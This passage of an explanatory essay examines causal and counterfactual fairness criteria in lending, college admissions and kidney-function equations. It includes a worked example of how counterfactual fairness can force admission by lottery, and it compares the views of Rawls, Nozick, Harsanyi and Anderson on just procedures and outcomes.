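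Some researchers think the problem doesn't need such an elaborate solution. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* dismisses the argument that race is too composite to be a cause, calling it an old "zombie." In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep a person's race fixed instead of imagining them as a member of another race, and ask what different starting conditions would explain a different decision. If a Black applicant would have needed a much higher starting income than a white applicant to get the same loan, that is evidence of unfairness.

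Analysts can also disagree about the graph itself. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) gives two observers different causal models of the same decisions. At a cutoff of 0.70, the first observer's model implies that approval rates would be 15 points lower if the applicants were women than if they were men, while the second's implies that they would be almost 4 points higher. Both estimates are counterfactual and keep each person's individual characteristics. The first observer would look for a link that harms women, while the second might see nothing to repair.

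### When a causal rule produces worse results for everyone

Another challenge is that causal fairness rules can make outcomes worse. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that wants its students to graduate and may also want a more diverse class. They prove that, for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies one of the main causal criteria is worse for both graduation and diversity than some other policy available to the college. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, dropping the criterion would let the college admit more people from the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates.

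Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme effect, because it forced the college to admit applicants by lottery. The college in the example sees only race and a test score. Under any policy, some applicants have the highest chance of admission. If their race had been different, they could have had any score, because race affects education in complicated ways. Counterfactual fairness requires their chance of admission to equal the average chance over those possible scores. Nobody has a higher chance than they do, so the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. Applying the same argument to that group shows that all applicants must have the same chance.

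A college might have 20 places and 20 applicants from each of two groups. In the disadvantaged group, 10 applicants have an 80 percent chance of graduating and 10 have a 40 percent chance. In the other group, 10 have a 90 percent chance and 10 have a 50 percent chance. On average, a lottery admits 10 people from each group and produces 13 graduates. The college could instead admit the 10 stronger applicants and one weaker applicant from the disadvantaged group, and 9 of the stronger applicants from the other group. It would then have 11 students from the disadvantaged group and expect 16.5 graduates, more of both than under the lottery.

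The theorem does not cover Tang and colleagues' rule, which came later and does not require a decision to stay the same when race changes. But the rule can have a similar effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, a counterfactually fair policy would admit people by age alone. In the Adult test with four links replaced, only sex, age and native country still affected the prediction. In both cases, the decision can depend only on facts that the objectionable influence did not affect, which tends to exclude the most informative ones.

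The result applies only to decision-makers who value graduation and are neutral or favorable toward diversity, all of whom would prefer another policy. It shows less about procedural fairness than it may appear to, because someone who also cares whether race influences the decision may accept a policy that produces fewer graduates to prevent it. A follower of Rawls, however, would find the loss to the disadvantaged group hard to ignore. A rule that reduces that group's places when a better alternative is available fails the difference principle, even if it describes fair treatment well.

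### Just history, average welfare and equal standing

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), agrees with Rawls that a fair process can make its results just, but he means a different process. For Nozick, people's holdings are just if they acquired them fairly from nature or from others who held them justly. The holdings need not also fit a pattern, such as the greatest benefit to the poorest. On his view, a private lender may therefore offer its own money on its own terms, and a law requiring it to score everyone as married would interfere with its rights.

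Nozick makes an exception for past injustice, which he thinks must be rectified. He suggests that when too little is known about the history to trace individual claims, a rough rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, assuming its members are the most likely victims. This argument unexpectedly supports a favorable reference value, but only as crude compensation until better information is available. The transplant network had better information, so it could give individual patients back the waiting time they had lost. A favorable reference value for everybody also helps people who never suffered the injustice.

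Like Rawls, Harsanyi imagines people choosing without knowing their own position, but he gives them an equal chance of being anyone. They would then choose the highest average welfare. Among the three institutions in the first table of incomes, they would pick (11, 50), whose average income is 30.5, over (12, 30), whose average is 21. They would do so even if each doubling of a person's income added the same amount of welfare.

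The two views recommend different kidney equations. Dropping the race term gave median errors of 7.1 for Black participants and 0.5 for everyone else, and refitting gave 3.6 and 3.9. Black participants made up about 14 percent of the validation group, so weighted by group size, these errors average 1.4 without the race term and 3.9 after refitting. Minimizing the average error therefore favors dropping the race term, while minimizing the largest group error favors refitting. Harsanyi would average the effects on patients' welfare, which may not be proportional to the errors. Averaging welfare is also different from scoring everyone with the population's average race or sex, a statistical correction that doesn't generally maximize average welfare.

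Harsanyi's approach counts harm to people outside the chosen group, which the search for reference values ignores. If a lender approves a man who cannot repay, the calculation includes his losses as well as a woman's gains.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objects to theories that treat equality mainly as a matter of who gets how much. She thinks the aim of equality is a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. To show how compensation can insult people, she imagines a government board that sends payments with letters explaining that the recipients are untalented or ugly. Telling an unmarried woman that the lender scored her as a married man could also insult her, even if she got the loan. By Anderson's standard, "minorities-as-whites" is a poor name for a bail policy because it could insult the defendants it is meant to help.

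Equal standing also depends on whether people can respond to decisions about them. Naudts and Vedder, who set a relational view of this kind against Rawls's distributive one, connect fairness to transparency, participation and the ability to contest a decision. In their example, an automated system that gives everyone who speeds the same fine is impartial, but it cannot make an exception for someone rushing to a hospital. A lender with carefully chosen reference values could have the same defect. The kidney task force allowed more participation by taking testimony from patients before choosing an equation, and a loan applicant could reasonably ask for a say in which links count as objectionable.
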